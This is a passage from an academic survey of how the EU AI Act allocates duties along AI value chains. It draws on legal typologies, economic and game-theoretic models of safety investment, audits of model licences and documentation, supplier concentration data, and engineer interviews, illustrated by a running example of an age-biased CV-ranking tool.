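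Engler and Renda define the AI value chain as the organisational process through which companies develop an AI system and put it into use. Like the Act's drafters, they leave out cost and profit. Using two expert workshops, they identified seven arrangements and worked out who would have been the provider in each under the Act's 2021 draft.

| Arrangement | Example | Provider under the draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
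| 1. A company develops a system for its own use | Software that assigns tasks to warehouse staff | That company |
| 2. A contractor develops a system for a client | Fraud detection inside a bank's software | The client |
| 3. A vendor sells access to a finished system through an application or API | Facial recognition | The vendor |
| 4. A vendor sells software that trains a model on the customer's data | Software that helps US colleges set tuition prices | Probably the vendor |
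| 5. A vendor sells a system that keeps learning from the customer's data | Voice assistants, robotic arms | The vendor, unless the new data changes the system substantially |
| 6. One developer trains a system and another fine-tunes it | A general chatbot retrained on insurance information | Depends on the first system's purpose and on how much the second developer changes it |
| 7. A company combines several systems | Exam monitoring that analyses video, sound and typing | Usually the company that combines them |

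Engler and Renda criticised the linear view, in which one company is responsible. That view fits the first and third arrangements well but fits the fourth badly, because the vendor controls the code but may never see the data, while the customer has the data but little access to the code. The law can name either as the provider, but neither can assess the whole system without the other's help.

The second arrangement lets a developer avoid the duties of a provider. A company that sells a bank a finished fraud detector is the provider, but if it builds the same detector as the bank's contractor, the bank becomes the provider of a system that it did not develop and may not fully understand.

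The Dutch firm in the running example belongs to more than one type, because it uses the US model through an API, as in the third arrangement, and combines it with other software, as in the seventh. Engler and Renda accept that many businesses fall between their categories. They also left out companies that only collect or prepare data, because the draft gave those companies no duties. Since the typology follows the law's list of responsible companies, it cannot be used to identify companies that lawmakers overlooked.

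### Access through an API or to the model itself

How a customer accesses a general-purpose model affects what the customer can check. A customer using an API can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot examine the model, and it pays for each test. If processing a CV costs the Dutch firm €0.01, checking one million CVs in two versions that differ only in the applicant's age costs €20,000, and the firm has to pay again whenever the model changes. A customer that has the model itself, meaning the file that results from training, can test it much more thoroughly and retrain it.

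The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also distinguished between API and open-source access in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023). A company that offers its model through an API can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse the model. It can do neither once it has published the model for anyone to download, so open-source access leaves the company with less control and its customers with more.

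### Different names for the same companies

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, 2023) classifies the participants in the value chain rather than the arrangements between them. *Developers* train a model, *deployers* adapt it to a particular use, *users* generate output with it professionally or privately, and *recipients* receive that output.

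Their deployer is the Dutch firm, but the AI Act's deployer is the German retailer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) also uses "deployer" for the company that adapts a model. A proposal to give deployers more duties can therefore apply to different companies, depending on who makes the proposal.

The category of recipients comes closest to including the job applicant, who is not an operator under the Act. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins (2025) also considers who suffers harm, and compares a healthcare AI supply chain in three imagined markets (vertically integrated, horizontally integrated and free) to show how a person's position and power affect the remedies available.

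### Which recommendations the final Act took up

In a September 2022 paper, Engler and Renda made six recommendations. The final Act most closely follows their recommendation on users, who must now assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system and tell the people affected that it is in use. Members of the European Parliament had already proposed both duties, so the similarity is not evidence that the paper influenced the law.

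Engler and Renda doubted that the maker of a general-purpose model could assess it for every possible use, and wanted only "soft commitments", such as a voluntary code and a statement of the model's intended uses. The Act went further by making documentation compulsory, in addition to having a voluntary code.

The Act partly reflects two other recommendations. Engler and Renda wanted to exempt the publication of open-source AI and regulate only its later use. The Act reduces the duties of open-source developers, but not for high-risk systems or models with systemic risk. Engler and Renda also asked legislators to clarify who the provider is in doubtful cases. Under the draft, a system could have two providers after another company rebranded it. Under the final Act, it has only one, but the Act does not settle the harder cases.

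The remaining two recommendations were to discourage, in high-risk AI, access to general-purpose models through an API and software that trains itself on the customer's data. The Act discourages neither, so the Dutch firm may build its tool on an API. As an alternative to discouraging API access, Engler and Renda had suggested making model makers collaborate with their customers before and after the sale. The written agreement that Article 25 requires is a step in that direction.

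### Teichmann's four principles

Teichmann proposes four principles for deciding which companies in a value chain should have a duty: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He argues that the AI Act already reflects them.

Suppose the US model rates CVs with early graduation dates lower, so the Dutch firm's tool ranks older applicants too low.

| Principle | Who should have the duty | In this example |
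| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Whoever shapes the AI or how people use it | The US company for the model, the Dutch firm for the scoring, the German retailer for the final decision |
| Foreseeability | Whoever could reasonably expect the harm | Mainly the Dutch firm and the retailer, which know that the tool ranks applicants |
| Benefit | Whoever gains from the AI | The Dutch firm, judged by income from this tool |
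| Capability | Whoever has the skills, resources and access to prevent the harm | The US company for retraining the model, the retailer for checking whom it rejects |

The ability to foresee harm and the ability to correct the model lie with different companies. The Dutch firm can expect age bias in recruitment but cannot retrain the model, while the US company can retrain it but may not know that anyone is using it to rank CVs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes this as a common problem: the companies that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers, but they prepare the models for the settings where harm occurs.

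Benefit is the only one of the four principles that needs the kind of figures economists collect on value chains. If the Dutch firm and the US company shared the cost of preventing age bias in proportion to their value added, the Dutch firm would pay about 90%. If the US company then raised its annual fee to €7 million, the Dutch firm's share would fall to about 32%, even though the bias and each company's ability to correct it would be the same. Value added is a rough measure of benefit, but profit would also shift with the fee. A company's share of the income can help decide who should pay for prevention, but it is a poor guide to who should carry it out.

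Teichmann does not rank the principles, which he expects to work together. For unclear cases, he suggests asking who controls the relevant part of the model and can deal with the problem. In this example, that is the US company. The AI Act instead makes the Dutch firm responsible for bias in the tool, and requires the US company to reduce risks only if its model has systemic risk. Teichmann reads Article 53 as requiring risk mitigation from every maker of a general-purpose model, so he overstates how closely the Act matches his principles.

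The control principle could also reward companies for giving up control. Teichmann defends lighter duties for open models by arguing that their makers can no longer control how others use them. But the makers chose to publish the models and may have foreseen some of the misuse.

Blycha and colleagues also base liability on control. They treat an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, and would make whoever controls a layer liable for failures in it. The Dutch firm would then not be liable for a fault in the model merely because it owns the finished tool. This seems fair to the firm, but the applicant might have to find out which layer the fault arose in.

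### The cheapest way to avoid a harm

Engler and Renda prefer an economic rule that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in 1970. It places a duty on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most effectively identify a risk and reduce it. The aim is to minimise a sum:

total cost = cost of prevention + harm that remains

Suppose that age bias in the CV tool would cost applicants €300,000 a year if nobody acted. The Dutch firm can test and adjust the tool for €100,000 a year, which prevents 80% of the harm. The US company can achieve the same result by retraining its model for €250,000 a year. The 200 employers can each spend €100 on teaching recruiters to question the ranking, which halves whatever harm is left. The number of employers and the cost of the Dutch firm's test come from the earlier example, and the other figures are invented.

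| Who acts | Prevention (€) | Remaining harm (€) | Total (€) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| US company | 250,000 | 60,000 | 310,000 |
| Dutch firm | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Employers | 20,000 | 150,000 | 170,000 |
| Dutch firm and employers | 120,000 | 30,000 | 150,000 |

If only one party could have the legal duty, it should be the Dutch firm. The employers would spend less on prevention but prevent much less harm. For this tool alone, retraining the model would cost more than it saved.

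The cheapest avoider can change as a model gains customers, even if the technology stays the same. If three companies have built recruitment tools on the same model, adjusting each tool separately would cost €100,000 per company, or €300,000 in total, whereas retraining the model once would correct all three for €250,000.

The last row shows that making one company responsible is not always best. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law to argue that if several parties can reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in preventing it. If only the Dutch firm had to pay for the harm, the employers could save €20,000 by not training their recruiters, even though the training would prevent another €30,000 of harm.

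Legislators seldom have figures like these and cannot easily put a price on discrimination, so they can only guess which role will usually be the cheapest avoider. Engler and Renda also distinguish between who can most easily detect a risk and who can best reduce it, two questions that the rule tends to combine. The retailer might be the first to notice that it is rejecting nearly all its older applicants, but it needs the Dutch firm or the US company to correct the tool. Engler and Renda argue that in such cases the companies have to share information, whichever of them has the main duty.

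### Bargaining over an AI model

The table treats each company's behaviour as independent of the others'. Game theory drops that assumption. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, describe two players: a *generalist* that develops a general-purpose model and a *specialist* that adapts it to one field. In the running example, these are the US company and the Dutch firm. The game has three steps:

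1. They agree how to split the revenue.
2. The generalist pays to bring the technology to a certain level of performance.
3. The specialist decides whether to pay for further improvement, and the product goes on sale.

Better performance brings in more revenue, and each player knows the other's costs. When the generalist invests, it takes into account what the specialist would do at the last step, so the game can be solved backwards from that step.

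In the paper's illustration, the generalist and the specialist agree to split revenue 80–20. The generalist brings performance to 21, and the specialist raises it to 25. If revenue is also 25, they receive 20 and 5 before costs.

A generalist that could dictate how revenue is split would sometimes leave the specialist a share. Suppose costs rise with the square of the improvement, and any given improvement costs the specialist half as much as the generalist. The generalist then earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue. If it took more, the specialist would do less work and there would be less revenue to share. This adds to Gereffi's account of powerful lead firms by showing when such a firm gains from paying its partners well.

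Laufer and colleagues also consider a generalist with many specialists. Some specialists contribute by improving the model, others "free-ride" by selling it without further work, and the rest abstain. The distinction matters for regulation because a free-rider may be legally responsible for a product it has added nothing to.

In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) study who gains when a government intervenes, using a game with one model provider and two competing companies that buy from it. Subsidies for computing power, or policies that promote price competition, can make all three companies and their consumers better off. Policies that promote competition on quality raise the provider's profits but reduce those of the two buyers.

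### When a weak safety rule makes a product less safe

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a regulator moves first, setting a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both. The generalist and the specialist then bargain and invest as before. Either can withdraw, and if one does, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let *a* be the safety of the US company's model and *s* the safety of the finished tool. If the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are:

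US company: s/2 − a²

Dutch firm: s/2 − (s − a)²

Without a rule, the Dutch firm adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever model it receives, because up to that point each increase in safety brings the firm more revenue than it costs. The US company also contributes 0.25, so the tool's safety reaches 0.50.

Now suppose that the regulator requires the Dutch firm, but not the US company, to bring the tool's safety to 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. The US company can then stop investing in safety, because the Dutch firm will do all the work needed to reach 0.40. The Dutch firm still makes a small profit this way and would otherwise have to leave the market. The tool's safety falls to 0.40, and the US company earns 0.200 instead of 0.188.

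The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several rules, with the revenue always split equally.

| Minimum safety | US company's contribution | Dutch firm's contribution | Final safety | US company's profit | Dutch firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for the Dutch firm | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.40 for the US company | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
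| 1.00 for the Dutch firm | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0.000 |
| 0.50 for the US company and 1.00 for the Dutch firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the Dutch firm reduces safety. In the paper's own example, the companies renegotiate the split and safety falls much less, from 0.50 to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this type will reduce safety whenever both players receive part of the revenue and costs are quadratic, as they are here. They found the same effect in simulations of nearly 50,000 games in which the players also invested in performance.

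A downstream rule cannot backfire if it requires at least as much safety as the market already provides. A minimum of 1.00 for the Dutch firm alone doubles the tool's safety but leaves the firm with no profit. Rules for both companies achieve the same safety and make both better off than without any rule. The companies could not reach this result just by promising it, because once the US company had done its share, the Dutch firm would earn more by doing less than it had agreed. Regulation makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for it.

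### Which assumptions carry the result

The backfiring effect occurs only if buyers pay more for safety. Otherwise, neither company invests in safety without a rule, and even a weak minimum can only help. This is true of the age bias in the running example, since no employer would pay more for a fairer tool. The warning applies better to qualities that customers notice, such as the reliability of a chatbot's answers.

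The shape of the cost function also matters. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the Dutch firm adds 0.25 whether the model it receives is safe or unsafe. So when the US company does less, the finished tool becomes less safe, until the legal minimum forces the Dutch firm to do more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses different assumptions and finds no backfiring. One provider invests in safety and then negotiates a fee with each of at least two competing customers. The customers invest too, but each aims for a fixed total instead of adding a fixed amount:

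customer's investment = target − provider's contribution

The customer invests nothing if the provider has already reached the target. If the target is 100, each customer adds 40 when the provider contributes 60, and 70 when the provider contributes 30. If the total would otherwise be 100, a legal minimum of 80 has no effect, while a minimum of 120 raises the total. Tsoy attributes the difference between the two results to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its simpler treatment of competition and bargaining.

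Which description fits better is an empirical question. A company with a clear target, such as a maximum error rate in a contract, would behave more like Tsoy's customers. A company with a fixed testing budget would behave more like the specialist in the backfiring game. Neither paper tests its predictions on real companies, and both assume that regulators can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly.

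Tsoy's provider may still invest too little. Its work benefits all its customers, but it negotiates with each of them separately after it has spent the money, so it does not recover the full value. The customers would jointly be willing to pay for a safer model, but separate negotiations do not lead to one. Making the provider liable for accidents changes the outcome little, presumably because the companies can adjust the fee to reflect who is liable. However, the applicant takes no part in that negotiation, and Tsoy's main measure of welfare does not directly count the harm accidents do to consumers.

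The AI Act partly resembles the combination that Laufer and colleagues warn about. It sets safety requirements for the Dutch firm, but if the US model poses no systemic risk, its maker mainly has to provide documents. Unlike in the game, however, the Act's requirements are not a single number, and the Dutch firm can demand help through the written agreement. If the US company could limit that help in practice, the game's prediction would become more plausible.

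### Whether the law should describe the chain at all

These arguments concern which company should have a duty. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, question whether a law should fix the roles in a chain at all. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to the project.

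EU policy has long favoured technological neutrality, the principle that the law should treat different technologies alike if they do the same job. Meyers and colleagues extend this principle to *value-chain neutrality*, under which the law should not favour one way of dividing work between companies over another without a good reason, such as accountability.

They cite telephony as a cautionary example. A 2002 EU directive defined a communications service mainly by whether it conveyed signals over a network, which fit traditional telephone companies. Internet calling services later offered customers much the same service, but they ran over other companies' networks and fell outside the definition. Some obligations therefore applied only to the older companies until a new code removed the distinction.

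Meyers and colleagues think the AI Act could become outdated in a similar way. Its rules are written for a sequence of model provider, system provider and deployer, and barely cover the cloud platforms that offer many companies' models. Some chains last only for a single request, while a system calls other services to answer it. A company in such a chain may be unable to tell which role it has, so fixed roles do not always provide the clarity that justifies them.

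The case for fixed roles is strongest before a product goes on sale, as Meyers and colleagues concede. If the US company, the Dutch firm and all 200 employers each had to carry out a conformity assessment at €50,000, they would spend €10.1 million, more than the tool earns in a year. If only the provider had to, the total would be €50,000. Naming one provider also lets the authorities know which company to approach first, and makes it harder for each company to assume that another has done the work.

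Meyers and colleagues want more flexible duties after the sale, because harm can arise in unexpected ways. Every company would have to ensure that it and the others had the information needed to comply and handle incidents. If the German retailer reported age bias that came from the US model, the Dutch firm would have to pass the report on to the US company, which the Act does not require.

A duty that falls on everyone is harder to enforce. If the report never reached the US company, the retailer could say it had told the Dutch firm, and the Dutch firm could say the report was too vague to pass on. An authority would have to decide what each should have known and shared. Meyers and colleagues recognise part of this problem, and call for guidance on what companies should share and for a way to settle disputes.

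Value-chain neutrality also conflicts with Engler and Renda's advice to discourage API access in high-risk systems. They would use the law to steer companies away from arrangements in which the provider cannot examine its own product. Meyers and colleagues would normally leave that choice to the market, but their exception for accountability could justify the same policy. The disagreement then depends on how much of a model a provider needs to see to answer for it, and on whether documents and test results from the model's maker can replace direct access.

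## Observation: measured AI supply chains and interviews with the people in them

Article 25 works only if companies know who their suppliers are and can get documents from them. Several groups of researchers have studied existing chains, some by counting published models and tracing their licences from one developer to the next, others by mapping deals between AI companies or interviewing engineers. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027, so all this evidence describes what companies do before the Act requires a written agreement with their suppliers.

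### Families of models

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish AI models and datasets for others to download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses records collected from 1.86 million models there. Developers who publish a modified model can name the model it came from, so the researchers could link parent and child models into family trees.

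One tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. Granite 3.1 has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tuned versions and thirteen are quantised copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers. Only two of the children have children of their own, yet the tree spans five generations. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep. Developers also merge models, so a model can have two or more parents.

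The Act's sequence of model provider, system provider and deployer leaves out most of these developers. Suppose four companies fine-tune a model one after another, each using a tenth of the computation that went into the original training. Together they use 40%, but none of them alone reaches the European Commission's one-third threshold for becoming a model provider. If the Dutch firm in the running example built its CV tool on the fourth company's version, only the original developer would have a model provider's duties, and its documentation would describe the model as it was before the four companies changed it.

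People also download many modified models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, 16% to models that developers trained further on large amounts of general data, and 4% to quantised copies. Downloads do not show whether or how people used a model.

### What changes from parent to child

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of 320,065 pairs of parent and child models. In about 48,000 pairs (15%), the child had a different licence from its parent. Most changes were from licences that restrict use towards *permissive* licences, which allow nearly any use, or *copyleft* licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms. Google's Gemma licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to include the licence. Children of Gemma models that have a different licence most often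 use Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains those bans.

Derived models also tend to have shorter documentation than their parents. A *model card* is a page where developers can describe a model's purpose, performance and risks. About two-thirds of the models have one, and the median card is 238 words long. When a parent and its derived model both have cards, the parent's is about twice as long on average. About 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests a program wrote them.

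Length is a rough measure, because a child's card may link to its parent's. A parent with many children probably also counts many times in the average, so a few well-documented models could account for much of the difference. But a parent's card cannot describe what later fine-tuning changed. If the fine-tuning introduced an age bias, the Dutch firm would need to learn of it from the child's card.

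Derived models also list fewer languages than the models they are built from, and increasingly list only English. A firm that ranks German CVs may therefore find that the version best suited to recruitment does not list German, although the original model does.

### Licence terms that do not reach the application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, tracked licences from AI models into finished software. They chose 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for Python files that named them. They then kept only the files whose code loaded a model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, which left 6,999 models in 136,375 software projects.

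The researchers compared the licences at each step using a table showing which terms are compatible. They repeated the comparison with the table used in the European Commission's licensing tool and with one from an earlier research project.

| Step | Conflicts by the table of Jewitt and colleagues | By the Commission's table | By the earlier project's table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
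| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The estimated rate of licence conflicts at the step from model to application ranges from 1.1% to 35.5%, depending on the table. Much of this gap comes from licences written specially for AI, which may forbid uses such as surveillance. The older tables do not cover these licences. In 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts at this step, the model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. If none of these counted as conflicts, the rate would fall from 35.5% to 5.3%.

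Whether they should count is partly a legal question. Jewitt and colleagues found that AI licences commonly let an application's own code have a different licence, as long as the original terms come with it. A permissive label on the application is therefore a reason to look for a breach, but does not prove one. Most of the conflicts also seem avoidable. In 86.4% of those between models and applications, the developer could have chosen a licence compatible with all the upstream licences.

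The same team published two more audits in 2026. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, by Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, examined 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive licences. These should be the easiest licences to comply with, because they require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice with the work. Yet 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the full licence text. Even where a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications kept the notice.

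By contrast, 74.2% of the applications had a complete text and notice for their own code. Software developers have put licence files in their projects for decades and have tools that check them. The difference suggests that habits and tools matter a great deal, and that much of the missing paperwork is not an attempt to hide something.

In the second audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains and found that 62.3% included at least one item with no declared licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of the chains where they could be traced, but every type of licence with stronger obligations survived in fewer than 7%. One widely used model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has a permissive label and is part of 1,656 applications. Of its 21 declared datasets, nine have no licence, and three have terms that require derived works to keep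 the same conditions.

The 62.3% figure is the share of chains with a problem, not the share of applications. The audit counts every combination of dataset, model and application as a chain, so that one model could account for as many as 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. A few popular datasets with missing licences can therefore have a large effect on the result, and they would be a good place to start fixing the problem.

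A false licence label can hide an expensive legal risk. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 books from a pirate library but circulated under the MIT licence, which the rights holders had not agreed to, so a developer who checked only the label would have seen no warning. As Jewitt and colleagues recount, a US court later held that Anthropic's training on books was lawful but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026.

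Both 2026 audits cover a small part of the market, because only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face declare their training data. Models that companies sell through an API, such as the US model in the running example, are also mostly missing. Its customers accept a contract and may never see a licence file. The data for the first 2026 audit date from 8 August 2025, six days after the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began to apply, so they are useful mainly as a baseline. Repeating the audit in a few years could show whether documentation of public models has improved, but it would still not cover the reports that a model maker sends privately to its customers.

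Licences are also an imperfect stand-in for the information that Article 25 covers. A licence is a short, standard text that already exists, whereas somebody has to produce safety information, such as error rates by age, before anyone can pass it on, so it would probably be passed on even less often. But a supplier that refuses to make the written agreement will risk a fine, while developers who drop a licence seldom expect a penalty.

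### Concentration among suppliers

Hugging Face shows how models are related but has little information about which companies sell one another chips, computing power or access. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces these relationships. The researchers began with 36 model companies and searched Google month by month for news of their deals. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 documents dated between November 2022 and October 2026. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 relationships. When the researchers compared 50 relationships with their sources, they found that 45 were correct in every respect and one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

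The resulting network has loops. Microsoft, for instance, is upstream of OpenAI because it has invested more than $13 billion in the company and provided it with computing power, but it is also downstream because it builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The AI Act assigns roles separately for each model and system, so a provider can still be identified despite such a loop. But if a fault appears, each company may be waiting for information from the other.

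The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four companies have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Dividing 1 by the index gives about 3.3, so the market is as concentrated as one with about 3.3 companies of equal size.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of the top 10% | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
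| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |

These are shares of reported relationships, not of sales. Once settled, ByteDance's plan to buy $14 billion of Nvidia chips in 2026 would count as one relationship in a given month, the same as a small software partnership. Cen and colleagues think an index based on revenue would probably be higher. The first row also combines chips with cloud computing, so it does not show how concentrated either is. Because the search started from 36 model companies, those companies were bound to look central.

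The researchers conclude that concentration is rising, since the top 10% of companies hold a growing share of the relationships. However, the equivalent number of equal companies they report is also rising, which points to falling concentration. Both measures can rise when many firms with only one or two reported deals join the network. The figures are therefore better evidence that a few companies have most of the relationships than that their dominance is growing.

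### What this means for a small customer

Suppose the Dutch firm asks the US company for error rates by age. The Dutch firm pays the US company €1.5 million a year, 0.0075% of the latter's invented turnover of €20 billion. The Dutch firm's entire revenue of €10 million depends on the tool, which depends on the model. If the US company refuses, it risks very little business, but the Dutch firm would have to find another model and test its tool again.

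Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that such unequal dependence gives large suppliers power over their customers. Their analysis is conceptual and draws on public examples, so it does not measure how often this happens. They describe AI services that bill by use, make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend, and offer standard contracts, at least to smaller customers. Such a supplier would probably write one standard document for all its customers to serve as the written agreement under Article 25.

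Changing supplier may help less than it seems. In one of the paper's examples, the same company provides the computers behind an AI service, supplies a second AI service to another cloud company, and hosts the finished application. The Dutch firm could replace the US model with a competitor's and find that both run on the same company's cloud.

Concentration can also make information cheaper. If it costs the US company €200,000 to test its model on recruitment tasks, it may not do so for one customer, but the cost is only €2,000 each if 100 customers need the results. Small firms might therefore get more by asking for the same document together than by negotiating separately, provided their tools are similar enough for one set of tests.

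Cobbe and colleagues use the term *accountability horizon* for the limit on how far a company can see along its own chain. A firm may know little about companies only one or two steps away. The chain can also change while a system is running. For example, software that detects a face in a video may call a second company's service to identify the person and a third company's service to raise an alarm. If it detects no face, neither company is involved.

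Commercial arrangements change as well. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues wrote that customers had to use Microsoft's cloud to access OpenAI's commercial services. The network that Cen and colleagues published in 2026 includes OpenAI's supply of models through Google's cloud. A list of suppliers that the Dutch firm drew up for its conformity assessment could be out of date before the tool needed a new assessment.

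Data protection law offers a different way to deal with changing chains. The EU's Court of Justice has held that several companies can be responsible for the same chain of data processing, each for the part it influences, even if it never has access to the data. This approach does not depend on fixed roles, but someone still has to establish which company influenced which part.

A user may not hear of a risk even when no supplier has refused to share information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal analysis that Microsoft funded, gives two reasons: the company that created the risk may be unaware of it, or the risk may arise only when several companies' technologies interact. A duty to hand over documents helps when the supplier has the information and is keeping it confidential. In the other cases, the companies would have to test the finished system, perhaps together.

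### Engineers who see responsibility elsewhere

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022), Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. They found the interviewees through public emails, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. Four were university researchers, seven contributed to open-source projects, and the others worked at eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals. The participants lived in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and all but one identified as men. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

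Many participants acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought that preventing it was someone else's job. Whose job it was depended on where they worked in the chain:

- *Upstream*, one participant compared himself to someone who makes equipment for making pipes. If a buyer used the equipment to make gun barrels, he did not know how he could have stopped it.
- *In the middle*, an engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". He expected the next engineer to know about bias.
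- *Downstream*, a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry was glad that programme managers dealt with the users. He was sometimes drawn into conversations with customers and thought he should not be.

Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets engineers split up a large project, but it can also lead them to treat other developers and the people affected by a system as outside their part of the work. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* describes a similar "nobody's fault" environment among companies, in which each can blame another part of the chain.

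Among the companies involved, the AI Act would make the Dutch firm responsible for the CV tool, whatever its engineers think, but it would not by itself settle who inside the firm does the work. One participant said that nobody had given him time for responsible AI, so he did not do it. Another had to fill in a privacy questionnaire but needed the IT department's help with the questions about data storage. The quality management system that the Act requires could help, because the provider must write down which staff are responsible for what.

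The interviews also include cases where engineers or their companies did act. One company cancelled a contract after the press reported how the customer was using its software. A team that had to build a system for tracking garment workers kept putting the project off until the client gave up. An engineer on that team had seen in the client's videos that people worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She might not have objected if her job had not included looking at the data.

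Knowing the customer also mattered. One company offered its software both as an open download and as a download that required an email address. A participant preferred the second because the company could then contact its users. Another participant expected to lose track of what clients were doing once there were 10,000 of them. For the AI Act, this means that a model maker with an anonymous sign-up process may be unable to warn the Dutch firm about a newly discovered fault.

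Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules without being asked about any particular one. This is some evidence that legislation can make a distant concern part of an engineer's job. But the concerns that became part of their work were mostly ones that fit into a defined task, such as measuring bias. A researcher on military AI worried about bias in the weapons but much less about whom his customers would aim them at. Similarly, the Dutch firm's engineers might measure the tool's age bias carefully without discussing whether employers should rank applicants by computer.

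A sample of 27 people, some of them the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also took place before most companies began building on today's general-purpose models and before the AI Act became law. They are more useful for showing how harm can go unaddressed even when nobody is trying to avoid responsibility, since each person had a plausible reason to expect somebody else to deal with the harm.

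Widder and Nafus recommend a change from "supply chain" to "value chain" thinking. They use "supply chain" to mean treating other people's code like a delivery of goods, with no further relationship after it arrives, and "value chain" to mean that companies stay in contact because their contributions combine to make the result better or worse. Their value chain idea is closer to Porter's linkages between firms than to the rules on who becomes a provider. Article 25 allows both approaches. The Dutch firm and the US company could meet the requirement for a written agreement with a document that nobody reads, or use the agreement to arrange joint tests and warnings about new versions.

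## Conceptual criticism: what the word "value" covers and leaves out

Widder and Nafus find the term "value chain" useful, but other scholars think it has become too vague to use in a law or too closely tied to money.

The word "value" causes difficulty partly because it can mean either what a buyer will pay or a principle such as fairness. EU texts move easily between the two. Casanovas quotes a passage from the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI ethics, in which Parliament expected rules based on values to bring the EU "added value" and a competitive advantage. The Commission's 2021 proposal linked duties for everyone in the value chain to dignity, privacy and other fundamental rights. Casanovas asks how the economic chain fits with these rights and considers the question unresolved.

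### The missing definition

Casanovas argues that the term entered the law through repeated use. That would help explain why it has no definition, since a legislator can repeat a familiar phrase without deciding what it excludes, as a definition would require. In his June 2026 article, he lists five chains that EU documents mention as if they were equivalent, without defining them: a chain of obligations, a chain of economic value creation, a supply chain, a global chain and a chain of compliance.

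These chains have different members. In the running example, the Finnish data centre belongs to the supply chain but not to the chain of obligations.

The Commission did define a related term, "data value chain", in the glossary to its 2021 impact assessment for the Act. The definition covers the steps from data capture and storage to analysis, after which the data become an input to other goods and services. Casanovas objects that the definition does not explain how to measure or compare value along the chain.

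Lorente (2025), in *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI*, also calls the AI value chain "a concept without definition". He finds that people often confuse it with the machine learning value chain, which concerns how a business builds machine learning into its operations.

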